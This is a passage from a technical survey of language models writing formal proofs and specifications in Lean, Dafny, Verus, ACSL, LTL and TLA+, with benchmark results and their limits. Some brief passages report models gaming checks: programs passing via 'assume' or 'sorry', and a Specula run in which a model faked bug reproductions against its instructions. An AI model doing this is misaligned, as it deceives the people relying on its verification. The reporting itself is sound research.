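One response is to make the trusted parts smaller. Leip argues that the checker and the processor model need to be built only once and can be used by many proofs, and that the statement about each program is much shorter than its proof. Working with compiled code helps because one processor model can replace separate models of C, Rust and every other source language. Keles agrees that this is an improvement but considers it a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux are still large and need checking themselves. Leip's argument also leaves out a risk of sharing. If 239 proofs rely on one model of RISC-V, many people have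 a reason to examine it, but a single mistake in it can affect all of them.

Another response is to check each finished proof independently of the agent that wrote it. Lean files can run programs while Lean processes them, and they can redefine notation, so a file may appear to prove one statement and actually prove another. A tool called comparator guards against this. It takes a file from the person who set the task, with the statement but no proof, and a second file from the prover. It then makes three checks:

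1. The prover's theorem is the same statement, including the definitions it depends on.
2. The proof uses only the axioms that the person has allowed.
3. Lean's kernel accepts an exported copy of the proof.

Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems accepts a solution only if it passes comparator. A person can also run the exported proof through a second kernel written by other programmers. A false theorem would then get through only if its proof exploited a bug in each kernel.

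Anthropic reports that a comparator checked its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparator confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers can therefore ignore the 13 million lines that Claude wrote. They only have to understand the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2.

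Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries, and Mathlib already contained it in Lean. The Signal project had no such ready-made statement, and its trusted text runs to 26,000 lines. Comparator can show that an agent proved the approved text and did not replace it, but people still have to review that text.

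## Program-contract languages and proof assistants

Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are in Rocq and the Signal proofs are in Lean, while many smaller experiments used Dafny or Verus. Even if people can rebuild the arrangement for another language, it may not work as well there.

Rebuilding is the easier part. Premise 1 needs a formal language with a sound checker, but the argument doesn't depend on which language is used. How well the result works may depend on how much of the language the model saw in training, how much of a proof the solver can find without help, and how informative the error messages are. These factors affect how often the checker accepts something. Premise 2 depends more on whether a computer can run the contracts, which makes them easy to test, and whether a reviewer can read them.

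### The largest number in C and Lean

ACSL is a language for writing contracts in the comments of C programs, and a tool called Frama-C checks them. In ACSL, the contract for `Largest` could be:

```
/*@ requires n > 0 && \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
*/
int largest(int *a, int n);
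```

The two postconditions are the same as in Dafny, but some of the lines above them are new. C passes an array as a bare address, so the contract has to state that the `n` positions starting there are usable memory. The `assigns` line forbids the function from changing anything the caller can see. Without it, a function could satisfy the postconditions by overwriting every element with 0 and returning 0, because they describe the array as it is when the function ends. Dafny forbids such changes unless the contract permits them.

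In Lean, the program is a function, and the contract becomes a theorem about it:

```
theorem largest_correct (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
    (∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ largest a) ∧ largest a ∈ a
```

The symbol ∈ means "is in", so the theorem doesn't need to refer to positions in the list. A Lean function of this type must return a number even for the empty list, and the theorem doesn't specify which number. A model that translates the contract from one language to another therefore has to handle memory, number types and undefined cases, none of which appear in the requirement.

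Readability can also depend on the tool. Serbanuta and colleagues translate Rust programs and their contracts into Lean so that a failed postcondition makes the translated function return an error. For a function that reverses the digits of a number, the resulting theorem is only that a certain function returns a result for every input in range. This correctly expresses the contract, but a reviewer has to read the Rust version to find out what the contract requires.

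### The vericoding benchmark

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a given formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. One set of tasks concerns arithmetic on numbers written as strings of binary digits. The contract for addition converts each string into an ordinary number and requires the result to represent the sum of the two inputs.

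The researchers tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the checker's error messages between attempts.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The task sets differ between languages, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the language. Bursuc and colleagues drew on the same eight sources for each language and used models to translate many of the specifications, but some tasks dropped out and others changed. They report another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because those specifications are weaker.

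Much of the gap between Lean and Verus comes from one source, the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, which supplied about 600 tasks in each language. The Lean versions use a feature that was new at the time, and the nine models together solved 7.6% of them, compared with 55.8% of the Verus versions. Without these tasks, the totals would be about 33% for Lean and 40% for Verus, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 7. On the binary arithmetic tasks, the models did better in Lean, solving 12.9% compared with 4.8% in Verus.

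The contracts also differ in strength. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful results, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Many of the weak specifications were in Verus. Since weak specifications are usually easier to prove, the Verus success rate may be too high.

For 157 of the problems, the models also received the ordinary-language description along with the specification. This brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if the formal specification already contains everything needed to write the program.

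Benchmarks built for a single language are even harder to compare. In Tan's overview, the Dafny benchmarks mostly require missing annotations or repairs, while several Lean benchmarks require a whole program with its proof. A model could therefore score 90% on a Dafny benchmark and 20% on a Lean one without being any better at Dafny than at Lean.

### Matched contracts

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses contracts with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, from sorting to maximum flow in a network. Experts wrote the contracts, and language models wrote the programs and proofs. A language model then judged whether each accepted program used the requested algorithm, since a slow sorting method satisfies the same contract as a fast one. This step also caught programs that passed the checker by using `assume` or `sorry`.

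In the table, the first number is the share of tasks the checker accepted, and the second is the share that also passed the judge.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 49% / 43% | 14% / 12% | 23% / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 56% / 40% | 26% / 25% | 9% / 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 42% / 30% | 8% / 6% | 5% / 5% |

In the vericoding benchmark, Dafny leads for every model, so easier tasks cannot fully explain its lead. Whether Verus or Lean scores higher depends on the model. With only 77 tasks, each task accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

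Dafny and Verus both normally use Z3, so the solver cannot be why results are so much better in Dafny. Gemini 3 Flash's errors suggest another reason. In Dafny, the model fixed most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the logic, while in Verus such errors persisted through all 15 rounds. Verus code has to follow Rust's rules as well as Verus's own, and its programs use machine integers, so the proof must also rule out overflow. In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that do not exist or failed to apply real ones.

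Training data is part of the explanation, but the number of examples alone is a poor predictor of performance. Li and colleagues counted 409 GitHub repositories with Dafny code, compared with over 15 million with Python. Dafny's resemblance to C# and Java, which models handle well, may matter more than the amount of Dafny in their training data. Lean may be at a disadvantage because, as Bursuc and colleagues suspect, models learned it mainly from mathematics rather than from proofs about programs.

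Matching has drawbacks too. To keep the meanings the same, Zhao and colleagues sometimes used definitions that are awkward in Lean, so the Lean scores may partly measure the difficulty of that style. A matched set can also show that a model does better in Dafny, but not whether the difference comes from the language, its libraries, its tools or the text available for training.

### Later results

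*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reused 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in 2025. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off and at most five attempts, solved 24.6%. On its own, this small gain would suggest very slow progress.

When GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten model calls and 95.0% within fifty. At ten calls it had submitted fewer than five proofs to Lean on average, so extra error messages do not explain the rise. Library search probably helped, because it directly addresses the problem of invented lemmas, but the experiment introduced all three changes together. Much of Lean's apparent difficulty in 2025 therefore came from how that year's experiment let the models work.

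The weaker GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0% within fifty calls. On binary arithmetic, GPT-5.4 had solved 32% of the tasks after twenty calls and 87% after fifty, so a limit of twenty calls would have produced a much lower score.

Serbanuta and colleagues translated VeriContest into Lean, so Verus and Lean can be compared using a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems it tried in Verus. Of those 50, 47 were also in the Lean set, and the model proved all 65 of their Lean theorems. The conditions differed, because in Lean the model could run the checker freely and consult other accepted proofs. In Verus it could do neither, but the reference proofs had been public for months and it may have seen them in training. Both success rates are so close to 100% that these problems can no longer be used to rank the two languages.

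The choice of model now matters more on such tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on every theorem it tried from a sample of ten, at every level of reasoning effort. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort or above.

To check the translation, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the restated contracts on right and wrong answers. They could test 658 of the 1,007 this way. Of the rest, 134 contained "for all" or "there is" conditions over too many values to try, and 169 had tests that did not finish. The researchers reviewed all 169 of the unfinished cases but only 20 of the 134. Whether a contract can be run therefore depends at least as much on its content as on the language it is written in.

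These are contest problems, and no matched set yet covers large systems. VeruSAGE, for example, contains only Verus code. The models also received finished specifications. In *VeriBench*, a Lean benchmark, coding agents must also write the theorems, and even with feedback from Lean the best agent, Codex, scored 0.42 out of 1. The score is a geometric mean of five factors, including whether the agent's theorems cover the reference ones, rather than a success rate, so one low factor pulls down the whole score. Still, it is far below the near-perfect results on given specifications.

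### Subtasks in five languages

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Informal to Formal*, tried to locate where models fail by dividing the work into six tasks:

1. break a requirement down into steps, in ordinary language;
2. write a complete proof or model from a requirement;
3. write one segment from a detailed description;
4. finish a proof that breaks off;
5. fill a gap in the middle;
6. add annotations to existing code.

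The tasks cover Rocq, Lean, Dafny, ACSL and TLA+. The researchers collected working examples from public repositories and had GPT-4o describe them in English. They used about 14,000 of the resulting pairs for training and 4,000 for testing.

In an earlier version, Cao and Lu's *From Informal to Formal* (2025), models without special training succeeded on average at 43.6% of the annotation tasks but only 10.6% of the segments and 8.7% of the complete proofs. The segment rates were 34.9% for ACSL, 16.0% for Dafny and lower for the other three languages. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these success rates are out of date.

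The ranking of languages is also weak evidence. The test set has 3,301 Rocq segments and 69 in Dafny. The Rocq examples come from Rocq's source code, whereas the ACSL examples, most of them one or two lines long, come from collections of worked examples. The ACSL figure may also include annotations that nobody proved. Cao, Lu and colleagues' fuller version, unlike the earlier one, distinguishes a basic check, mainly of syntax, from a check in which Frama-C also has to prove the properties.

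Measuring the effect of examples is more informative because it compares results within the same language. Three examples in the prompt raised the success rate on segments by about half in Dafny and more than fivefold in ACSL. Training on the 14,000 pairs helped even more. One model trained on them, with about 7 billion parameters, averaged 27.3% across the tasks, slightly above the 27.1% of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Performance in a rare language can evidently improve quickly with examples, so a low first score is a poor reason to reject a language.

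### Generated contracts for C

Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, generated annotations for 355 C programs in five ways. Three used language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1), each with one attempt and no feedback. The other two used a rule-based script and a Frama-C plugin that adds claims about run-time errors, such as division by zero. The researchers then used Frama-C to try to prove the annotations with each of four solvers.

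With Z3, it proved on average 94.6% of the obligations from DeepSeek-V3.2's annotations, 83.1% from OLMo 3.1's and 82.1% from GPT-5.2's. The averages for the two conventional generators were 99.1% and 72.6%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which generator had which average. Each average covers between 113 and 205 runs, depending on the generator, rather than all 355 programs.

Beg and colleagues conclude that the conventional generators are more reliable. That holds at most for getting proofs accepted, because the generators make different claims. The plugin's annotations say nothing about whether a result is right. The script, for its part, copies its postconditions from the code. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but contains this line:

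```
if (a < b) return a; else return b;
```

The script's rule produces a contract that requires the result to be `a` if `a < b` and `b` otherwise. Frama-C can prove this contract, and the function returns the smaller number. Beg and colleagues also found trivially true conditions among the models' annotations. The experiment involved no requirements, so it cannot show how well any of the generators would support premise 2 in C.

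### Writing in Dafny and compiling to Python

A team could write its programs in one verifiable language and compile them to others, without rebuilding the arrangement of model and checker for each language. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2025, with Dafny as the intermediate language and Python as the language the user wants. Dafny can also compile to Java and other languages, so one proof could be reused for several target languages.

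In one prototype, the user describes a task in a chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a specification in Dafny and explains it in ordinary language, and the user corrects the explanation until it seems right. The model then writes the program and proof, retrying after each error. Finally, Dafny generates extra tests and compiles the program to Python.

Their example is a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three:

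```
f(0) = 0,  f(1) = 0,  f(2) = 1
f(n) = f(n−1) + f(n−2) + f(n−3)
```

In one demonstration, the user typed n−4 instead of n−3. This made f(3) depend on f(−1), which does not exist, so Dafny would reject the definition. The model apparently fixed this by adding f(3) = 1, and the result verified. The new definition no longer gave the sequence the user wanted, but the explanation mentioned the extra case, and the user noticed the typo.

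The user never sees the Dafny specification, the proof or the verifier's messages, so they don't need to learn a formal notation, but they are agreeing to an explanation that could be wrong. As a safeguard, a model rebuilds the Dafny program from the explanation, as in Clover, but here a model rather than Dafny judges whether the rebuilt program is equivalent to the original. Someone who reads only the Python would also not see the missing postconditions that Vempaty and colleagues found in their reproduction.

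The prototype produced a program for 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and 127 of those programs passed all the tests. Its overall pass rate was therefore 77%, compared with 86% when the same model wrote Python directly. Using direct Python whenever the prototype failed to finish would have raised the rate to about 88%. The model and the scores are old, and the tests do not measure what the proofs add.

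Compiling Dafny to Python adds to the code that must be trusted. The Python program is only as reliable as Dafny's compiler, the runtime library that the compiled code needs, and any code that connects Dafny's data to ordinary Python data. Python allows a list such as `[3.14, "bar", None]`, but a Dafny list holds elements of one type, so the program has to wrap each element in a special type. After compilation, the wrapped elements do not compare as equal to ordinary ones. Li and colleagues wrote adapters for some cases but doubt that this will scale.

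The prototype also had a language model tidy the compiled code, without checking that the code's meaning stayed the same. This puts an unchecked step after the proof. The benchmark runs mostly used the compiler's output without this tidying.

Some translation failures are visible. In their reproduction, Vempaty and colleagues found that 209 of the 9,731 accepted programs for one benchmark did not compile to Python. A translation that compiles but behaves differently from the accepted program is more dangerous. Breen and colleagues guard against this by running the compiled Python on the original tests, which can reveal a mistranslation but not rule one out.

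A single language would not settle premise 2 either. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, supports the search for such a language but treats whether a specification fits its purpose as a separate problem that language design can do little to solve. Fedorin also points out that existing tools use different logics, suited to different kinds of claim, so the designer of one language for everything would have to choose among them or combine them.

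Serbanuta and colleagues translate in the other direction. The program that people run stays in Rust, and a tool produces a Lean version for the proof. Their translator must also be trusted, but programmers can keep their language and libraries and compare the two versions directly. The two versions gave the same outputs on all 19,555 test cases, which came from 105 of the programs. The method still restricts what people can write. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, the tools could not handle the original code or contract, so the researchers first had to change it, for instance by replacing hash tables with plain lists.

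## Temporal logic and system-design languages

The contract for `Largest` relates a single call's input to its result. Much important software, such as a lock shared by many threads or a database spread over several servers, never finishes with a result. People want to know what such a system can do over time, such as whether two threads can ever hold the lock at once and whether a waiting thread will eventually get it.

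### One sentence, several formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for claims about runs of a system, where a run is an infinite sequence of states. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

```
G p      p holds now and in every later state
F p      p holds now or in some later state
X p      p holds in the next state
p U q    q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that
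```

"Every request is eventually granted" becomes

```
G(request → F granted)
```

In every state, a request implies a grant in that state or a later one. Formulas that look much the same can mean something quite different:

| Formula | Meaning | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| `G(request → X granted)` | A grant comes in the state right after each request | A grant two states later is too late |
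| `F granted` | There is at least one grant | After one grant, the system can ignore all later requests |
| `G F granted` | Grants keep coming forever | A system that stays idle because nobody asks violates it |
| `(G request) → F granted` | If every state has a request, there is at least one grant | If requests ever pause, the system can ignore them all |

Only the brackets have moved in the last formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reports the `G F` mistake in practice. Without help, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B translated "Every message is eventually delivered" as `G F delivered`.

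Even the right formula allows a single grant to answer ten requests and sets no deadline. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at some strictly later time. Without a deadline, no test can refute the formula, because a grant that hasn't come after an hour may still come in the second hour. A model checker can refute it by finding a loop of states that the system can repeat forever without granting the request.

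"Until" is another trap, because `p U q` requires q to happen eventually. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a computer-architecture society, discusses a sentence that begins with "Globally" and forbids two grants from holding together "until it is allowed". It presents this as the correct translation:

```
G(!(g0 & g1) U a)
```

Because of the outer G, this is equivalent to

```
G(!(g0 & g1) or a)  and  G F a
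```

The two grants may coincide only in a state where permission holds, and permission must keep returning forever. The sentence does not mention permission returning, and many readers would also take it to mean that the ban ends for good once permission is given.

### Translating sentences into LTL

The formula comes from nl2spec, a 2023 tool that was an early attempt to use a language model for this translation. The model splits the sentence into fragments and translates each one, so that "do not hold at the same time" becomes `!(g0 & g1)`. The user can correct, add or delete these translations before the model translates the whole sentence again. A person can judge a fragment much more easily than a nested formula. In this example, however, the fragments are all correct, and the problem is in how G and U combine.

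On 36 sentences that experts chose for their difficulty, OpenAI's Codex got 44% right alone and 86% after a user corrected it, according to scores reproduced by Andresel and colleagues. GPT-3.5 improved from 33% to 58%. Both models are long obsolete, but the gains give some idea of how much a user's corrections can help.

Industrial requirements are written in longer sentences. For *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as which signal has which value, but combined them into a correct formula for only 49 of the requirements (44%). In one case it left out the operator F ("eventually"), so the formula required a navigation system to produce its output in the same state in which a mode became active. Ma and colleagues got 88.4% of the formulas right with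 their own system, in which the model only fills in a tree of conditions and time scopes and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL.

These scores depend on the reference formulas, which can be questionable too. Another requirement is that a craft uses a weighted average of two sensors unless it switches to one sensor or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses the until operator U, which requires one of those events to happen eventually, although "unless" does not normally imply that. A craft that keeps using both sensors forever violates the reference formula but satisfies GPT-4o's rejected one.

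Andresel and colleagues built LTLGuard for organisations that want to keep their requirements on their own computers. It combines models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with three conventional tools. One retrieves similar sentences with known translations, another restricts the model's output to the grammar of LTL, and a parser returns any remaining errors. With all three tools, the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B rose from 10% to 93% on 70 test sentences, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7% to 39%.

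With Qwen2.5-14B, LTLGuard scored 75% on nl2spec's hard sentences, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as a stored example. Without those examples it scored 50%, or 64% if other plausible readings also counted. One of the sentences, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", can refer to states where a and b are both false or to states where at least one is. LTLGuard produced the benchmark's reading when the store held a matching example and the other reading when it did not. Changing the stored formula also changed the output. A team could deliberately store examples of what its own stock phrases mean, which would give the model evidence about intent that the sentence alone does not contain.

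LTLGuard also checks whether all the formulas can be true together. Suppose every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made:

```
G(request → F granted)  and  G(not granted)  and  F request
```

No run satisfies all three formulas. The first two do not conflict, because a system that never receives a request satisfies both. When the researchers reworded the middle requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as `G(not request)`, which means that no request is ever made. That also conflicts with the last formula, so the check exposed a mistranslation. When the wording was "requests are never granted", one version of LTLGuard joined the three formulas with "or", which removed the conflict.

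A wrong formula that contradicts nothing, such as `G F delivered`, passes this check. Showing the person a run without any messages, as ARTEMIS might, would be a better way to catch the error.

LTLGuard starts from a list of requirements that somebody has to compile. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani et al., 2026) starts from a free-text description of a robot's job, such as delivering coffee. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracts the requirements, discards those that the target formalism cannot express, and translates the rest into queries for the model checker UPPAAL. These queries are similar to LTL formulas and are used to find the probability that something happens within a time limit. The pipeline filters the requirements because a language model that has to translate all of them may produce a formula even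 for something the formal description leaves out, such as damage to the robot.

Across three scenarios, 56 of 72 translations (77.8%) were correct. A language model judged 31 of those 56 to be correct. The figure covers only the last step, for which the researchers supplied requirements they had written and filtered by hand. The automatic filter classified 63 of 71 requirements correctly and wrongly discarded only 3 of the 52 expressible ones. Extraction missed 28 of the 71 requirements, including some about battery charge and human fatigue. If the steps succeeded independently at these rates, about 44% of the expressible requirements would get through the whole pipeline (0.606 × 0.942 × 0.778). Requirements the filter rightly discards still matter to the people who work with the robot, so somebody has to make sure they are met in another way.

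### A lock in TLA+

An LTL formula covers what people want from a system. A model checker also needs a description of the system, and a TLA+ specification can contain both. Here is a spinlock, a lock for which waiting threads simply keep trying. It is a simplified version of an example that Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, took from the Asterinas operating system:

```
Init == locked = FALSE /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]

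Start(t)   == /\ pc[t] = "idle"
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "trying"]
              /\ locked' = locked

Acquire(t) == /\ pc[t] = "trying"
              /\ locked = FALSE
              /\ locked' = TRUE
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "holding"]

Release(t) == /\ pc[t] = "holding"
              /\ locked' = FALSE
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "idle"]

Next == \E t \in Threads : Start(t) \/ Acquire(t) \/ Release(t)

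MutualExclusion ==
    Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "holding"}) <= 1
```

`Init` is the start condition, in which the lock is free and every thread is idle. `Next` is the step relation, in which `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or" and `\E` means "there is". A name with a prime mark stands for the value after the step. `Acquire` is possible only if thread t is trying and the lock is free, and afterwards t holds the lock. `MutualExclusion` is the invariant that TLC checks.

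TLC needs a fixed set of threads. With n threads this lock has

```
2ⁿ + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹
```

reachable states. Either the lock is free and each thread is idle or trying, or one of the n threads holds it and each of the others is idle or trying. That makes 8 states for two threads, 6,144 for ten and about 11.5 million for twenty. TLC can search all of these, but a pass for ten threads does not cover eleven.

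Whoever writes the specification has to decide what counts as a single step. `Acquire` tests the lock and takes it in one step, which is right for Asterinas because its code uses a processor instruction that does both together. If the code instead tested the lock and then took it with a separate assignment, two threads could both find the lock free and both take it. The specification above would still pass, because it would still treat the test and the assignment as one step.

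In TLA+, the claim "every thread that tries eventually holds the lock" is false for this specification, because nothing in it forces any step to happen. To prove that something eventually happens, specification writers therefore add fairness assumptions. Weak fairness means that a step that stays possible must eventually happen. It doesn't help here, because `Acquire` becomes impossible each time another thread takes the lock. Strong fairness means that a step that becomes possible again and again must eventually happen. It makes the claim true if holders also always release the lock. But a real spinlock doesn't guarantee strong fairness, and a thread can lose every race for the lock. A person or a model writing the specification can thus get the claim accepted by assuming something the system does not provide.

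In 2025 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, model-written specifications violated 8.3% of "never" properties and 41.9% of "eventually" properties. Missing or wrong fairness assumptions caused many of these failures.

### TLA+ from prose

Bisharat and colleagues measured how well language models write TLA+ from a description in ordinary language. They used four kinds of prompt, based on published specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's collection of examples. In two, the models were given the comments from a specification and had to write the whole specification. In the other two, they were given half or more of the specification and had to write the rest. The main experiment used 25 open-weight models and 26 specifications, for 2,600 runs. In the best settings, 26.6% of the results had valid syntax and 8.6% passed TLC.

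Those two figures come from different prompts. The highest syntax rate came from a prompt with three worked examples, and the 8.6% from one that adds guidance on each part of a specification. Under the other three prompts no result passed TLC, but nearly all of those failures came from the test harness, which could not find the modules it needed or ran into conflicts between directories. The data therefore cannot support the study's conclusion that only the guided prompt works. Even with guidance, 110 of the 122 classified TLC failures involved an invalid configuration file, which need not mean that the design was wrong.

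The choice of models also matters, since many have fewer than 10 billion parameters and all are old by now. They used the mathematical sign ∧ where TLA+ requires `/\`, added semicolons as in C or Java, and in at least 243 files left out the line that ends a module. A short script could fix many of these errors. GPT-5, tested separately with the worked-examples prompt, produced valid syntax all 26 times and passed TLC 7 times. The harness had failed on the open models with that prompt, so 7 may be an undercount.

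A specification that passes TLC may still not match the prose requirements. For example, a design in which nothing ever happens satisfies every "never" property that is true at the start.

### The Etcd specification

Etcd is a data store that keeps copies of its data on several servers, which use the Raft protocol to agree on the order of changes. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes how the SysMoBench team asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of Etcd's Raft code. The result had valid syntax, ran in TLC and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about Etcd.

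That specification correctly described Raft, and experts had examined the published version for years. But it contained too little about Etcd to support the refinement argument needed to apply a TLC result to Etcd's code. Language models are especially prone to this failure with famous protocols because they produce likely text, which for these protocols is the textbook account rather than the code of a particular system.

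SysMoBench is a benchmark that tests for this difference. It gives the model the source code of one of eleven systems, with a list of the actions to describe and the details to leave out. It scores the resulting specification on whether its syntax is valid, how much of it TLC can run, how well it conforms to the code, and what share of expert-written properties hold. To measure conformance, the newer version records the real system as it runs and splits the record into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the specification allows each step.

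In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on all four measures for the spinlock. For Etcd, it scored 100% on syntax but 7.7% on conformance, and the three other models did not reach the conformance test. In the 2026 rerun, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on properties. Gemini 3.1 had the highest properties score, at 81%.

SIGOPS describes two mistakes Claude Sonnet made in specifying ZooKeeper, a coordination service whose servers elect a leader. In the code, a server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. The specification added every vote to a set, so old votes stayed and could count towards a majority. The specification also mishandled messages from later election rounds. A ZooKeeper server that receives one advances its own round number, then processes the message. The specification let a server process only messages from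 its own round or earlier ones, so a server in round 1 could never react to a message from round 2.

A description that allows too little can hide real bugs, because TLC never visits the states where they occur. This is more dangerous than allowing too much, which usually leads to false alarms that somebody can investigate. The mistake about rounds makes the description too restrictive, because it rules out something that happens in ordinary elections.

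A 2026 review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench*, asks whether conformance scoring favours line-by-line copies of the code over good abstraction, which is much of the reason for using TLA+. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification coarser than the recorded steps can fail, and in their 2025 tests an agent that translated code statement by statement did better on Etcd than one that wrote freely. But the ZooKeeper mistakes change who can win an election and when, so they can't be excused as abstraction. A low conformance score is therefore a reason to examine the failed steps before blaming the model.

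### Specula

The same research group has built a system to close this gap. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read a system's code, documents and bug reports, work out which properties it should have, and write the TLA+ specification. The agents then run two checks that catch opposite errors. Recorded steps of the real system reveal a specification that allows too little, and TLC reveals one that allows so much that it breaks a property.

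A wrong description could easily pass either check alone. For Kudu, another data store, an agent had to repair a description that did not fit the recorded steps. Its first repair let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. This fitted every recorded step, but it also let a delayed message delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on. TLC found the violation, and the agent then restricted overwriting to entries that conflict.

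When TLC finds a violation in a description that fits the code, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real program. With Claude Opus 4.8 as its usual model, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89, and developers have so far confirmed 68. One is a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler since 2021. The median run took 3.7 hours and cost $57.

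On five of these systems, Specula reached 100% conformance and found 62 bugs, while plain Claude Code with the same model reached 70% and found 2. The surrounding process evidently matters a great deal, but so does the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs, and in six cases the model faked a bug reproduction by forcing the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

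Conformance of 100% means that the specification fits the recorded steps. Code that did not run during the recording remains unchecked, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can still differ from the system in ways they did not catch.

Specula derives its properties mainly from the system itself. It cites code or comments as evidence for 87% of them, and bug reports or similar discussions for 74%. This can help when a system deliberately departs from the textbook design. The textbook property for Raft is that an agreed entry is on disk on most servers, but MongoDB can be set to report agreement once most servers have the entry in memory. Specula found in the revision history that the developers had chosen this for speed, so it wrote a weaker property to match. But the same reasoning could turn an old mistake into a specification if enough of the code and comments are consistent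 with it. Specula finds places where a system contradicts its own records, which are only indirect evidence of what its users want.

It also rarely checks the kind of requirement that began this section. 99.1% of the properties it generated are of the "never" kind. It checks for missing progress mostly by searching for deadlocks, and that would not reveal a server that stays busy but ignores one request forever.

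### Alloy, Event-B and hardware assertions

The model and the checker divide the work in the same way across all of these languages. The assurance that a pass provides varies, depending less on the notation than on whether the tool checks what people will actually use. Dafny checks the program itself, while TLC checks a separate description, which can be consistent in every respect and still describe the wrong system.

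Alloy, a language for describing structures and the relations between their parts, is in the same position as TLA+. Cheng and colleagues extended SysMoBench to Alloy and to PAT, another model checker, and concluded that current language models are less proficient in both than in TLA+. The earlier Alloy and PAT studies they cite cover smaller tasks, such as puzzles and repairs to specifications with planted errors.

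In Event-B, engineers start with an abstract design and add detail in stages. The method requires them to prove at each stage that the new version is consistent with the previous one. These proofs can preserve a property of the first design in versions close to the code, though this helps only if the first design was the right one.

Hardware is closer to the case of Dafny. Chip designers write properties as SystemVerilog assertions, a notation that builds on LTL. As SIGARCH explains, tools such as JasperGold check them against the designers' own description of the circuit, so nobody has to write a second description for the checker. For two processes that share a resource, the assertions could express these three formulas:

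```
G(r0 → F g0)  and  G(r1 → F g1)  and  G not(g0 and g1)
```

Suppose the requirements are that each request eventually leads to a grant and that the two grants never coincide. If a language model writes `G F g0` or `F g0` for the first requirement, the assertion is wrong in the same way as the matching formula for requests and grants, even if the circuit description is exactly the one sent to the factory.

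## Narrow languages for formats, policies and plans

Dafny, Lean and TLA+ can describe almost any program or system, while a domain-specific language covers one kind of thing, such as message formats or refund rules. Domain-specific languages are at the far end of the spectrum of specifications that Lahiri describes.

A narrow language removes many chances for error. One that describes only the fields of a message has no loops or threads to get wrong. A narrow language can also limit questions to those a solver can answer. Rules built from yes/no values, fixed categories and comparisons with fixed numbers cannot express an equation like x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, so a solver can in principle always decide whether two of them conflict. When a tool generates the program from the description, there is no separate program to verify.

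A domain expert should find such a language easier to read, but may not. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that determine who may do what in a cloud system. Administrators often struggle to confirm that such a policy permits exactly what they intend. A tool that summarises precisely which requests a policy allows raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

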